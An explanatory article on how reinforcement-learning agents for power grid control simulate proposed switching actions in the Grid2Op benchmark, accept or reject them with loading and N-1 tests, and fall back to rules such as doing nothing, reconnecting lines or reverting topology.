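# Simulating grid actions before executing them, and falling back to rules when they fail the check

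## Grid control and the reason for checking an action first

A transmission grid is the high-voltage network that carries electricity from power stations to the substations that supply towns and industry. A transmission system operator, such as RTE in France, runs the grid from a control room and changes its configuration when equipment comes close to a limit. Since 2019, a series of competitions has drawn researchers to the idea that a software agent could do part of this work. Most of these researchers train the agent by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Such an agent can still propose an action that overloads a line. Many designs therefore simulate the action first to predict its effect, and a component called the shield then accepts or replaces it. The fallback is the single action or whole controller that takes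 over after a rejection.

### How an overload spreads

Current heats a power line, and the heating rises with the square of the current. A hot conductor expands and sags. In *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation*, a white paper for newcomers to power systems, Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2020) write that a line carrying too much power for too long can sag until electricity jumps to the ground, which they give as the cause of the 2003 blackout in North America. They add that cables or transformers can also fail outright. Every line therefore has a thermal limit, and disconnecting a line is better than letting it sag.

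When a line disconnects, generators still produce the same power and customers still use it, so the flow moves to the remaining lines and may push one of them over its limit. If that line disconnects too, the others have to carry even more. This is called a cascade, and it can end in a blackout.

The power on each line depends on how much each generator produces, how much each customer draws and how the lines connect them. A power flow is the calculation of voltages and line currents from these three inputs. Operators cannot assign power to a particular line, so they control the flows indirectly by changing the inputs. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2022) reports that dispatchers at RTE change how lines interconnect (a topology action), pay producers to change their output (redispatch) and, when they must, limit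 wind and solar generation. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) points out that topology actions cost almost nothing, while redispatch costs money.

A network of three substations can show all of this. Plant A produces 150 megawatts (MW), plant B produces 90 MW, and a city at C uses the full 240 MW. Three lines of equal impedance (opposition to current) join A to B, A to C and B to C. Two thirds of plant A's power flows directly to the city and one third flows through B, because that route has twice the impedance. Plant B's power splits the same way. The figures in brackets are line loadings (rho), each a line's current divided by its thermal limit, so a value above 1 means an overload. The table uses megawatts instead of current, since the two rise and fall together while voltage is steady, and it ignores losses.

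| Situation | Line A–C (limit 200 MW) | Line A–B (limit 100 MW) | Line B–C (limit 100 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 130 (0.65) | 20 (0.20) | 110 (1.10) |
| Open line A–B | 150 (0.75) | out | 90 (0.90) |
| Shift 60 MW of output from B to A | 150 (0.75) | 60 (0.60) | 90 (0.90) |
| Open or lose line A–C | out | 150 (1.50) | 240 (2.40) |
| Lose line B–C | 240 (1.20) | 90 (0.90) | out |

At the start, line B–C is 10% over its limit. Opening the nearly idle line A–B removes the overload, because plant A's power can no longer reach the city through B. Redispatch also removes the overload on B–C, but moving 60 MW costs money. Opening A–C makes the situation far worse, though it looks much like opening A–B because each action takes one line out of service.

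Operators also plan for the next fault. Under the N-1 rule, the grid must stay within its limits after losing any single element, and an N-1 check tests for this. The three-line network fails this check even before any switching, since losing either line into the city overloads the other. Changing how the two plants share the output would not help, because the remaining line would still have to carry all 240 MW. Opening A–B clears the present overload, but a fault on A–C would then cut off plant A.

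Real grids offer far more choices. Inside a substation, each line, generator or load connects to one of (usually) two busbars, which are metal bars that serve as shared connection points. Moving some of these elements to the second busbar splits the substation into two nodes and redirects the flows. A substation with n connected elements has 2^n possible busbar assignments. In *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2021) count 66,918 possible topology actions on a competition grid with only 36 substations. Conventional optimisation is difficult at this scale. Van der Sar and colleagues note that the problem becomes NP-hard (no known method solves every case efficiently) once it includes all the switching options.

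A learned agent is appealing because its neural network can propose an action in one quick pass. Nothing in the network enforces the physics of the grid, so the proposal needs to be checked before it is executed. That check takes one power flow calculation, while an exhaustive search for the best action would take one for every candidate.

### Grid2Op and the competitions

Most of the evidence on such agents comes from Grid2Op, an open-source Python package that RTE developed for the competition series Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN). The first edition, in 2019, ran on an older platform. Grid2Op divides time into steps, usually of five minutes. At each step the agent receives the state of the grid and chooses an action, and the package runs a power flow to calculate the next state. The environment handles voltage control and balances generation with demand, so the agent's main task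 is to keep lines within their limits. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes week-long episodes of 2,016 steps for the 2020 competition at the NeurIPS conference.

Published accounts of the rules differ, partly because each environment can override the defaults and newer versions have added settings. Grid2Op reached version 1.12.6 in October 2026. The current documentation page, Grid2Op's *Parameters*, describes two kinds of overload. In a soft overflow, the flow exceeds the line's thermal limit, and the line disconnects if the overload lasts longer than the default tolerance of two steps, or ten minutes. In a hard overflow, the flow exceeds twice the limit, and the line disconnects immediately. After either kind of disconnection, the line stays out for ten steps, or 50 minutes.

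By default, Grid2Op lets an agent reconfigure one substation and change the status of one line per step. The default cooldown, the wait before an agent may act on the same equipment again, is zero. The 2020 competition had stricter rules, under which agents could not act too often on the same equipment and had to wait a few hours to reconnect a line after an outage.

In the three-line network under the default rules, neither acting nor doing nothing is safe unless the agent checks the consequences first. If the agent does nothing, line B–C trips once its ten minutes of tolerance run out. Line A–C then carries 240 MW, at a loading of 1.20, and also trips unless someone intervenes. If the agent opens A–C, the loading on B–C jumps to 2.40, past the threshold for an instant trip, and the city loses its supply in a single step.

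Lines can also go out of service for reasons other than overload. Grid2Op models maintenance, which the agent knows about in advance, and unplanned outages such as a tree falling on a line. It also has an opponent, a component that disconnects lines to imitate faults or attacks. In the robustness track of the 2020 competition, the opponent disconnected one of the most heavily loaded lines at random times. The agent cannot reconnect the line during an attack. Grid2Op's *Opponent Modeling* includes settings for the length of an attack and the minimum time between attacks.

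The opponent brings the benchmark closer to N-1 practice but does not reproduce it. Van der Sar and colleagues describe the basic rules as an N-0 setting, in which the agent need not prepare for any fault, while real operators work to N-1. Surviving one sampled attack shows that the agent can cope with that outage on that day, whereas an N-1 check covers every outage of a single component.

An episode ends early, in a "game over", if a load or generator loses its connection, if the grid splits into separate parts or if the power-flow equations have no solution. In 2020 the organisers scored each test week on the cumulative cost of operating the grid, rescaled so that an immediate blackout scored −100, doing nothing throughout scored 0 and completing the week scored 80. Reducing the operating cost further could add up to 20 points. The 2022 edition added up the costs of energy losses, the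 agent's actions and any blackout, again on a scale from −100 to 100 with 0 for doing nothing.

Doing nothing scores 0. It is also a common fallback, so a shield that replaced every proposed action with it would score 0 however good the agent was. A positive score therefore requires some interventions that help. These were not easy to find. In the 2020 robustness track, the winning team, from Baidu, averaged 59.26 over 24 test weeks, compared with roughly 25 for the organisers' rule-based expert system. The ten best teams in each track all used Grid2Op's simulate function, which lets an agent try an action on a forecast of the grid before committing to it.

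These results still come from a model of a grid. Grid2Op's documentation describes the package as a research testbed that nobody has tested in production.

### Replacement, projection, masking and penalties

Replacing a bad action is one of several ways to prevent it from being executed on the grid. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts methods with hard safety guarantees by what they do to the agent's action. It starts with a safety function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if verification shows that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise.

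Action replacement lets the agent choose any action, which goes ahead if φ(s, a) = 1. Otherwise, a replacement function supplies another action, which need not resemble the original. It may pick at random from the actions that pass, or use a failsafe controller. The Simplex architecture, a standard design in control engineering, similarly switches to a trusted controller. In the three-line network, an agent might propose opening A–C. The simulation gives a loading of 2.40, so the shield substitutes an expert rule's choice, such as opening A–B.

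Projection also intervenes after the agent has chosen, but it looks for the safe action closest to the proposed one. This works well for quantities. Suppose the agent proposes to shift 20 MW from plant B to plant A, which would leave line B–C still slightly overloaded, at 1.03. The nearest shift that brings the loading down to 1.00 is 30 MW, so projection would raise the figure to 30. Switching actions have no such scale. It is unclear, for example, whether opening line A–C is closer to splitting substation B or to opening line A–B. Krasowski and colleagues warn that a usable measure of distance may not exist when actions are discrete, as they are for any agent that mainly changes the grid's topology.

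Masking removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. For discrete actions, the mask sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero and scales up the rest so they sum to one. This requires knowing in advance which actions are unsafe. On the 36-substation grid, building a complete mask would take 66,918 power flow calculations at every step. Zhou and colleagues, whose agent won both tracks in 2020, consider testing every action unacceptably slow. Their agent instead does something similar to masking on a short list. It simulates the 100 actions to which its neural network gives the highest probability, discards those that break the rules, and takes the remaining one with the lowest maximum line loading.

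Penalties, by contrast, affect what the agent learns and do not change the actions it proposes once it is running. During training the agent loses reward whenever it breaks a limit, which usually makes it safer. Krasowski and colleagues class penalties as soft constraints, which carry no formal guarantee. The designer may leave something out of the reward, and even a correct reward cannot ensure good behaviour in states unlike those in training. Zhou and colleagues raise the same objection for power grids, where violations do the most harm during emergencies. The benchmark *RL2Grid* (2025), which builds on Grid2Op, includes constrained versions of its tasks, in which an agent must earn reward while respecting stated limits. Learning under such constraints is also a soft method in Krasowski and colleagues' terms, but it has the advantage of not needing an explicit model of the system, which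 the other approaches require.

Some experimental evidence supports replacement. Krasowski and colleagues compared it with projection and masking on two standard control problems, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small quadrotor aircraft. All three methods kept the system safe, and replacement gave the best average performance over five learning algorithms. Neither task has much in common with a grid of 118 substations, so this is at most weak evidence for using replacement in grid control. Six of the 47 works in their survey concern power systems, and four of those six use projection. The stronger argument for using replacement with switching actions is practical, since it needs neither a measure of distance between actions nor a test of every action in advance.

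A shield is also "provably" safe only under conditions that a grid shield may not meet. The safety function must never accept an unsafe action, so its model has to cover all the real system's possible behavior that affects safety. Each accepted action must also leave at least one safe action available at the next step, and so on to the end of the episode. A single power flow calculation for the next five minutes checks much less than this. It would accept opening A–B in the three-line network, with no loading above 0.90, but would not show that one more fault could cut off plant A.

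## How a proposed action is simulated and judged

A check starts from the agent's latest observation of the grid. According to Grid2Op's *Observation* documentation page, this includes the output of every generator, the demand at every load, the loading of every line and the busbar to which each element connects. It also includes counters that affect what the agent may do next, such as how long a line has been overloaded and how long a substation remains in cooldown.

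An action takes effect in the next step, when generation and demand will have changed. The shield therefore keeps the present topology, applies the proposed action to it, and uses a forecast of generation and demand five minutes ahead. It then runs a power flow on this predicted grid, which gives a loading for every line. Most designs reduce the result to its highest value:

ρ̂max(s, a) = the largest predicted loading ρ̂ of any line after action a in state s

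The verdict comes from comparing this number with a limit, or with the same number for another action.

Some proposed actions can't be compared by loading because they break a rule, for example by switching a line that is still in cooldown, or because the power flow has no solution. In *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024) set the loading to infinity whenever a simulation ends in a game over, so that the action loses every comparison.

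The rule check can also reject good actions because of how they are written. Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, found that substation actions in Grid2Op usually assign a busbar to every element, including the ends of lines that are out of service. Grid2Op rejects actions that assign a busbar to an out-of-service line. A single line outage therefore ruled out every prepared reconfiguration at the substations at both ends of the line, which may be where reconfiguration is most needed. When the researchers removed these assignments and re-evaluated an existing RL agent, its mean competition score rose from 37.13 to 39.40.

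### Grid2Op's simulation tools

The simplest way to run the power flow in Grid2Op is the simulate function, which takes an action and returns the predicted observation, the reward and a flag for whether the episode would end. An agent can request a later step if the environment has forecasts that far ahead, or chain calls to simulate a second action on the result of the first. An example agent in Grid2Op's *Model Based / Planning methods* simulates each candidate action, then simulates doing nothing until the forecast grid fails, and picks the candidate that lasts longest.

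Chaining simulated steps matters because the end-of-episode flag can miss a failure that takes more than one step to develop. In the three-line network, the overloaded line B–C trips only after ten minutes, so simulating the next five minutes does not raise the flag. The shield has to check the line loadings or simulate several steps ahead.

The Simulator object lets the designer replace the forecast with any generation and demand, for example to test whether an action would still work if demand were 5% higher. Grid2Op's *Simulator* lists several departures from the normal rules: the object ignores cooldowns, leaves overloaded lines connected, has no opponent, and does not drain batteries as they are used. After A–C opens, for example, it would show line B–C at 2.40 but would not disconnect it. This makes the Simulator convenient for measuring how bad an overload would be, but the designer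 must test for cooldowns and cascades separately.

The third tool, the forecast environment, is a full copy of the environment loaded with forecast data. An agent can step through it as it would through the real episode, so it suits longer plans. The environment fixes how many steps are possible. Users can supply their own forecasts instead, and the check then depends on their quality.

Grid2Op has one setting that caps simulate calls per step and another that caps them per episode. Both default to −1, which means unlimited. Zhou and colleagues write that an agent can call the function only once per step. But their agent simulates 100 candidates at each step, so they are probably referring to how far ahead the function simulates.

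### Four acceptance tests

The simplest test uses an absolute limit. The shield accepts an action if ρ̂max is below 1.0, or below a smaller value if the designer wants a margin. The test takes one power flow calculation and works well while the grid is healthy, because an action that causes an overload on a healthy grid is almost certainly a mistake.

The same test can do harm once a line is already overloaded. Suppose the highest loading is 1.08, and rising demand would push it to 1.12 if nothing were done. The simulation predicts that the proposed action would lower it to 1.03, but a shield with a limit of 1.0 still rejects the action. If the fallback is to do nothing, the loading reaches 1.12 instead of 1.03, which heats the line about 18% more, since (1.12 / 1.03)² ≈ 1.18.

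The loss is greater when a remedy needs two actions in successive steps. Suppose that, after the first action, a second would take another 0.05 off the line's loading and bring it to 0.98 before its tolerance ran out. Without the first action, the line would still be at 1.07, and the shield would reject the second action as well.

Remedies often take more than one action. De Jong and colleagues compared two rule-based agents on a small grid with 14 substations. The greedy agent always takes the action with the lowest predicted loading, while the N-1 agent also considers line outages. The greedy agent immediately followed 7.5% of its actions with another, compared with 36.4% for the N-1 agent. The N-1 agent's rate was higher because more of its actions left the loading high enough to require a further response.

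A relative test avoids the problem by comparing the proposal with doing nothing. It accepts action a if

ρ̂max(s, a) < ρ̂max(s, do nothing)

This comparison takes two power flows, and the action in the example passes because 1.03 is below 1.12. The agent in *Managing power grids through topology actions* (Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues, 2023) makes this kind of comparison when it considers returning to the reference topology. It simulates both returning and keeping the current topology, then chooses the better option.

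Comparing the predicted loading with the current loading, instead of with the predicted loading under doing nothing, saves one power flow but can lead to the wrong choice. The Verify agent of de Jong and colleagues uses this shortcut, replacing the proposal with doing nothing only if the predicted loading is above both 1.0 and the current loading. It would accept the action in the example, since 1.03 is below 1.08. If the action would instead give 1.10, the agent would reject it for exceeding 1.08, although doing nothing would give 1.12. The agent can make the opposite error when demand is falling. If doing nothing would bring the loading down to 1.02, it would still accept an action that gives 1.06.

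Because a relative test looks only at the highest loading, it can accept an action that overloads more lines. For example, an action might reduce the worst line's loading from 1.12 to 1.09 while raising three others from 0.90 to 1.05, leaving four overloaded lines instead of one. A designer could guard against this by also counting the overloaded lines, which needs no further power flow calculation.

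Other shields simulate the agent's possible actions in the order the agent ranks them, stopping when one brings the loading below a target. The target is still an absolute limit, but the shield rejects the whole list only if every action fails to meet it. Zhou and colleagues' agent has no such target and takes the action on its list with the lowest predicted loading. If doing nothing is always on the list, the agent can never choose an action with a higher predicted loading than doing nothing.

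The strictest of the four tests is an N-1 check on the grid as it would be after the action, which requires one more power flow calculation for each line.

The table shows the tests applied to the same example, in which the present loading is 1.08 and the predicted loading is 1.03 with the proposed action and 1.12 with no action.

| Test | Verdict on the proposed action | Power flows needed |
|---|---|---|
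| Below 1.0 | Reject | 1 |
| Below 1.0, or no worse than now | Accept | 1 |
| Better than doing nothing | Accept | 2 |
| First candidate below 0.90 | Reject and try the next candidate | 1 per candidate |
| Safe under N-1 | Reject, since a line is overloaded even without an outage | Up to 1 plus the number of lines |

Even a crude check can prevent many failures. De Jong and colleagues trained a neural network to copy their rule-based agents, then ran it with and without the Verify test. Without line outages, the test raised the share of one-day episodes the agent completed from 96.27% to 98.95%, removing about 70% of the failures. With random outages, the share rose from 86.33% to 89.62%, removing about a quarter. They had noticed that the unchecked network sometimes lost a whole day through a single bad action, which is the kind of failure a one-step simulation can catch. The test probably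 removes a smaller share of failures under random outages because a forecast for the next five minutes does not include a fault that has yet to happen.

### The soft-label agent

Hassouna and colleagues built an example of the ranked-list design using imitation learning, in which a neural network learns to copy an expert program's decisions. Their expert is a greedy agent that, when any line exceeds 90% loading, simulates all 2,030 actions in its set and takes the one with the lowest ρ̂max.

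Ordinary imitation would teach the network only which action the expert took. This wastes information, since the expert has simulated 2,029 other actions and several may be nearly as good. The authors instead give every action a share of the credit, called a soft label:

Ψ(a | s) = exp(e_a / τ) / Σ exp(e_a′ / τ), where e_a = 1 − ρ̂max(s, a) and τ = 0.01

The sum runs over all the actions in the set. An action that leads to a loading of 0.85 gets a share about 2.7 times as large as one that leads to 0.86, and about 150 times as large as one that leads to 0.90. The network learns to reproduce these shares from a graph of the grid, and so it ranks all the actions by how likely they are to relieve the lines.

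Once trained, the agent repeats the following loop every five minutes:

1. It reads the highest line loading. If this is below 90%, it either does nothing or returns to the reference topology, provided that a simulation shows the return would not push the loading above 80%.
2. If the loading is above 90%, the network ranks the 2,030 actions.
3. Starting at the top of the ranking, the agent checks that the action is feasible and simulates it for the next step.
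4. It executes the first action that brings ρ̂max below 90% and ignores the rest of the list.
5. If no action meets the target, it does nothing.

The agent also reconnects lines automatically whenever it can, since the network does not learn to switch lines.

The last step applies an absolute limit, so it can reject actions that would help. If the best of the 2,030 actions would reduce the loading from 1.08 to 1.03, the agent rejects all of them and lets the loading rise to 1.12. The greedy expert would have taken that action. The network's ranking also has no effect in this case, because the agent has no rule for choosing the least bad option.

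The agent still performs better than the greedy expert it learned from. On the 118-substation grid from the 2022 competition, its mean score over 52 test weeks and 20 random seeds was 43.84, compared with 37.91 for the expert. A network of the same type that learned only the expert's first choice scored 38.28 with the same loop. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the better ranking, and the experiment does not show whether accepting the first action below 90% is a good rule. The experiment did not include an obvious variant, which would choose the action with the lowest predicted loading in the fifth step if that is better than doing nothing.

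### Checking for the loss of a line

Published agents use weaker versions of the N-1 test. They usually rank actions by how the grid performs under the worst outage, without requiring it to withstand every outage.

The N-1 agent of de Jong and colleagues does nothing while the highest loading is below 0.97. Above that, it simulates every action without an outage and keeps those with a ρ̂max below 1.0. For each action it has kept, it simulates the loss of each line on a list and records the highest loading in any of these cases:

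ρ^(N−1)(a) = the largest ρ̂max(s, a, l) over the listed lines l

The agent takes the action with the lowest value, as long as that value is finite. An outage may therefore still overload a line, provided it does not end the episode at once. If no action has a finite value, the agent falls back to the greedy choice.

The list leaves out some lines because the grid could barely operate without them, whatever the agent did. Hassouna and colleagues also exclude line 93 of their 118-substation grid, since losing it always starts a cascade within three steps. If such a line were included, its loss would be the worst case for every action and hide the differences between actions. Excluding these lines makes sense for ranking actions, but a grid that passes the check is still exposed to some of the most damaging outages.

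In the tests with random outages, an opponent disconnected a line for four hours twice a day. The N-1 agent completed 92.39% of days and the greedy agent 81.79%. The N-1 agent handed control to the greedy agent during each outage, so its advantage must come from how it prepared the grid beforehand. The opponent attacked only lines that the greedy agent could manage without, so the test provides little evidence about harder outages.

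Results on larger grids are less clear. Hassouna and colleagues added an N-1 step to their soft-label agent, which simulates line outages for the ten highest-ranked actions and chooses the one with the lowest worst-case loading. If every option would overload a line in some outage, the agent chooses the one with the lowest loading when no lines are out. The mean score rose only from 43.84 to 44.43, and the median fell slightly. The standard deviation across seeds was more than 3 points for both agents. They report significance tests against four other agents, but not against the same agent without the N-1 step.

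Lehna and colleagues applied N-1 checks mainly when preparing their action set. On the 36-substation grid from the 2020 competition, they searched for actions that kept the worst loading low after a line outage. They added 300 of these to an existing set of 208, and their rule-based agent tries the new ones first. Its mean score over 30 seeds rose from 38.44 to 41.88. The increase is statistically significant, but the agent also had more than twice as many actions to choose from, so the N-1 criterion may not account for the whole increase.

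### The cost of checking

A full N-1 check of one candidate action on a grid with 186 lines takes 187 power flows, one with all lines in service and one for each line outage. Checking 200 candidates takes 37,400 power flows, and checking all 2,030 actions in the soft-label agent's set takes 379,610.

Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Grid2Op* gives a rough idea of how long this would take. A laptop ran about 1,150 steps per second, each including a power flow, on a 118-substation grid while the agent did nothing. At that rate, 37,400 power flows take a little over half a minute, while 379,610 take five and a half minutes, which is too long for a five-minute step. These are order-of-magnitude figures. Changing the topology may slow the calculation, while running the cases in parallel would speed it up, since they are independent.

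The number of power flows also depends on whether the action passes. A strict N-1 test can reject an action at the first outage that fails, but it must run all 187 power flows before it can accept one. The soft-label agent, which works through a ranked list of actions, needs only one power flow if its first choice passes, but must run all 2,030 to find that nothing does. It is therefore slowest when the grid is in the most trouble, though at the laptop's rate this would still take only about two seconds.

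De Jong and colleagues measured decision times for their 14-substation grid on an Apple M1 processor. The table lists these times and the share of days completed with random outages. Every agent in the table does nothing when loading is below 0.97.

| Agent | What it simulates when active | Days completed | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | Nothing | 86.33% | 0.57 ms |
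| Verify | The network's proposal | 89.62% | 11.4 ms |
| Verify + greedy | The proposal if loading is below 1.0, otherwise every action | 93.76% | 32.9 ms |
| Verify + N-1 | The proposal if loading is below 1.0, otherwise every action and listed outages | 95.17% | 92.6 ms |
| Greedy | Every action | 81.79% | 677 ms |
| N-1 | Every action, then listed outages for those below 1.0 | 92.39% | 4,700 ms |

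The single check accounts for about 95% of the Verify agent's decision time, but 11 milliseconds is trivial when the agent has five minutes. Even the N-1 agent's 4.7 seconds would be acceptable. Scaling to a larger grid is difficult because it has more actions and more outages, and the number of power flows is the number of actions multiplied by the number of outages.

Simulating more actions does not always give a better result. The greedy agent simulates every action but completes fewer days than the neural network, which simulates none. An action that gives the lowest loading five minutes ahead may leave the grid vulnerable to the next outage. The network learned partly from the N-1 agent, and the authors suggest that it also favours common actions that work in many situations. The two combined agents do best, and they save time by searching widely only when a line is already overloaded.

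### Ways to simulate less

The most common way to reduce the number of simulations is to shorten the list of actions in advance. Lehna and colleagues started from a set of 208 actions chosen by the competition team Binbinchen. Across many scenarios, the team's program simulated every possible topology action whenever loading was high and recorded the best one. The team then kept the actions recorded most often. Over 97.9% of the original actions belonged to a single substation with many connections.

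A reduced set of actions is quick to search, but the shield may find no action that works when one of the discarded actions would have. The set is also specific to one grid, so operators would have to repeat the search that produced it after a significant change to the network.

Ranking the candidate actions further reduces the number of simulations needed. Lehna and colleagues report that a network trained to copy the rule-based agent chose the same action only about 37% of the time, but the agent's action was among the network's top 20 in 92% of cases. Simulating those 20 actions instead of all 208 would therefore usually find the same action as a full search. Zhou and colleagues found that their agent's performance rose steadily as it simulated more candidates.

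Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, replace most of the simulations with a learned estimate. They first train a neural network on simulated examples to predict the highest loading that would follow each action. When the grid enters a hazardous state, this network estimates the loading for every feasible action, and the agent keeps the K actions with the lowest estimates. A second network, trained by RL, gives each of these a score, which the agent adjusts for the estimated risk:

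adjusted score = learned score − β × estimated loading / τ

Here β sets how much the risk estimate counts, and τ sets how sharply the estimate separates good actions from bad ones. The agent turns the adjusted scores into probabilities to choose its action. The "Gibbs prior" in the title is the probability distribution given by the risk estimate alone. It is proportional to exp(−estimated loading / τ), the same form as the soft labels above. Hassouna and colleagues calculate the loadings with power flows and use them for training, while Dogoulis and Cordy estimate them with a neural network during operation.

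The baseline for comparison with the method was a search that simulates every action, except on the largest grid, where it was a specialised agent adapted from the winner of a 2023 competition.

| Grid | Actions, and number kept | Reward compared with the reference agent | Decision time per step | Reference agent's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 209, keeps 64 | Almost identical | 0.032 ms | 0.190 ms |
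| 36 substations | 66,978, keeps 512 | 94.6% | 0.924 ms | 184 ms |
| 118 substations | 73,357, keeps 512 | 62% | 32.4 ms | 81.5 ms |

The saving is largest on the middle grid, at about 200 times. On the largest grid, the agent survived an average of 435 of 2,017 steps, or about a day and a half out of a week, while the specialised agent survived 718. The paper attributes part of this gap to its agent taking only one action per step where the benchmark allows several, and names a better risk estimate for large grids as future work. The tests used only five episodes per grid. The times are not comparable with those of de Jong and colleagues, whose greedy agent needed 677 milliseconds on a 14-substation grid, over 3,000 times the figure here. Averaging over many steps that required no decision may explain some of the difference.

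This design is a weaker shield than simulation because its estimate can be wrong about an unfamiliar state and isn't constrained by the physics of the grid. Dogoulis and Cordy mention an optional screening stage, but their main procedure executes the chosen action without first running a power flow on it. Adding that check would require one power flow, which takes about a millisecond at the laptop rate above.

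A designer can also screen candidates with a simpler power flow. The full calculation, AC power flow, solves nonlinear equations for voltages and currents and usually needs several rounds of approximation. DC power flow assumes steady voltages and ignores losses, so its equations are linear and a computer can solve them much faster. The megawatt figures for the three-line network come from this kind of calculation. The shield would run DC power flow on every candidate, discard the clearly bad ones and run a full AC check on the rest. If screening reduced 2,030 actions to 20, a full N-1 check would need 3,740 AC power flows instead of 379,610.

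The DC stage should use a looser limit than the AC stage, for example 1.1 when the final limit is 1.0, because the AC check can catch actions that the DC calculation wrongly passes but cannot recover those it wrongly rejects. The AC check is also needed because the DC calculation cannot detect voltage problems. Grid2Op's Simulator supports this arrangement because the designer can change its solver, and the Grid2Op page mentions a machine-learning model as one possible replacement. For N-1 checks, the same page points users to a dedicated security-analysis tool instead of a loop over the lines.

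## What replaces a rejected action

When a shield rejects a proposed action, something has to replace it in the same step. The replacement can range from doing nothing to handing the grid over to a complete second controller. More elaborate fallbacks can fix more kinds of problems, but they take longer to compute and depend more heavily on the model of the grid. Many agents try several fallbacks in turn. Some also apply simple rules, such as reconnecting lines, at every step, whether or not the shield has rejected anything.

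### Doing nothing

Doing nothing never breaks a rule and needs no calculation. It works if the present configuration can carry the next five minutes' flows. On a healthy grid the configuration nearly always can, because generation and demand change little from one step to the next. But when a line is already overloaded, as B–C is in the three-line network, doing nothing leaves it overloaded.

Van der Sar and colleagues measured how long a grid survives without intervention, using the 14-substation grid and episodes of about 8,000 steps, or four weeks. Without an opponent, an agent that never acted survived 20.90% of the steps on average, or about six days. A line was over its limit in only 0.185% of time steps, so doing nothing was almost always harmless. But the agent never finished an episode, because an overload that needed a response eventually occurred. With an opponent disconnecting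 lines, it survived 1.92% of the steps, or about 13 hours.

These figures make doing nothing look worse than it is as a fallback. The baseline agent stays passive for the whole episode, whereas a shield does nothing for one step and then considers a new proposal. The baseline also never reconnects a line, so every attack leaves the grid permanently weaker. The opponent in these tests is also so severe that even an agent that searched through every available action survived only about 9% of the steps.

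If the shield rejects three proposals in a row during an overload and does nothing each time, the overload outlasts the line's default tolerance and the line trips, as it would have without an agent. A shield that uses the relative test already simulates doing nothing, so it can detect when this would leave a line overloaded and search for a better action.

### Reconnecting and disconnecting lines

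In Grid2Op, a line that goes out of service stays out until the agent reconnects it. The simplest active fallback is to reconnect each line as soon as its waiting time ends, because a grid is usually more robust with most of its lines in service. Van der Sar and colleagues trace the rule to the winner of a competition in spring 2020, and most later agents have adopted it.

Reconnection can also cause an overload. Suppose an agent in the three-line network has opened A–B, which lowered the other two lines to 0.75 and 0.90. Closing A–B again would return B–C to 1.10. Van der Sar and colleagues avoid this by simulating each reconnection first, and their agents carry it out only if it improves on the action they would otherwise take.

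The opposite rule disconnects a line that has been overloaded for several steps. The line would trip soon anyway, and disconnecting it first can shorten the outage. In the robustness track of the 2020 competition, according to Lehna and colleagues, a line that tripped stayed out for at least ten steps, while one that the agent had disconnected could be reconnected after three. Disconnecting the line just before it tripped could therefore cut the outage from 50 minutes to 15. PowRL, an agent from 2022, instead uses the rule to prevent permanent damage to the line.

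Forced disconnection makes sense only if nothing else can relieve the line and if the rest of the grid can carry its flow. The three-line network fails the second condition, because opening B–C would push A–C to 1.20.

Van der Sar and colleagues tested both rules, along with a return to the reference topology, on agents they trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used RL algorithm. The table gives averages over five training runs. Each rule was active in both training and operation, and the conditions each agent faced were the same in both. No agent completed an episode against an opponent, so the opponent column gives the share of steps survived.

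| Rules in use | Episodes completed, no opponent | Steps survived, with opponent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 3.75% |
| Reconnect lines | 78.6% | 5.74% |
| Reconnect, and disconnect overloaded lines | 81.4% | 5.87% |
| Reconnect, and revert to reference below 0.80 | 77.2% | 5.62% |
| Reconnect, and revert to reference below 0.90 | 87.8% | 6.03% |
| Reconnect, and revert to reference below 0.95 | 87.6% | 6.26% |

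Without an opponent, lines rarely go out of service, so reconnecting them makes no clear difference. With an opponent, agents that reconnect lines last about 50% longer than those that do not. Forced disconnection has little effect in either setting because the agents almost never find a case where it helps. Each figure comes from only five training runs, so differences of two or three percentage points may well be noise.

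### Returning to the reference topology

Each topology action suits the flows at the time, but after a dozen of them the grid may be in a configuration that doesn't suit any particular flows. Returning to the reference topology undoes the accumulated changes. Designers justify this rule by the belief that a grid is most stable in its reference topology. That cannot always be true, because agents usually leave the reference topology when it is close to overloading a line.

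For this reason, agents normally revert only while the highest loading is below some threshold, and simulate the change before making it. They may also need precautions against switching back and forth. The agent that won the 2022 competition waits a minimum period between reversions. Another agent reverts only between 3 and 6 in the morning, when the grid tends to be calmer. Reversion therefore mainly prepares the grid for the next problem, and is a poor replacement for an action rejected during an overload.

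The rule works well as preparation. In van der Sar and colleagues' tests without an opponent, it raised the share of completed episodes from 78.6% to about 88% when agents could use it at loadings up to 0.90 or 0.95. With a threshold of 0.80, they used it less often and the share did not improve.

With an opponent, the gain was only about half a percentage point of steps survived. Lehna and colleagues found a much larger effect on the 36-substation grid, also with an opponent. They added reversion below 0.80 to a rule-based agent that already had extra actions chosen to withstand line outages. Its mean score rose from 41.88 to 48.90, about twice the improvement from the extra actions. One possible reason for the difference is that the opponent usually ended episodes on the 14-substation grid within two days, leaving few calm periods in which to revert. Lehna and colleagues' improved agent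 lasted longer, completing four of the 24 test weeks under all 30 random seeds.

### An expert system that ranks switching actions

Unlike the earlier rules, an expert system starts from the overloaded line and works out which switching actions are likely to draw power away from it. The expert system used as a Grid2Op baseline builds a graph of how flows would redistribute, using line outage distribution factors. Each factor is the share of one line's flow that moves to another line when the first one opens. In the three-line network, all 110 MW on B–C would move to A–C, so the factor is 1. On a larger grid, the flow would spread over several routes. The expert system uses the graph to rank the available actions, simulates the top-ranked ones and takes the best.

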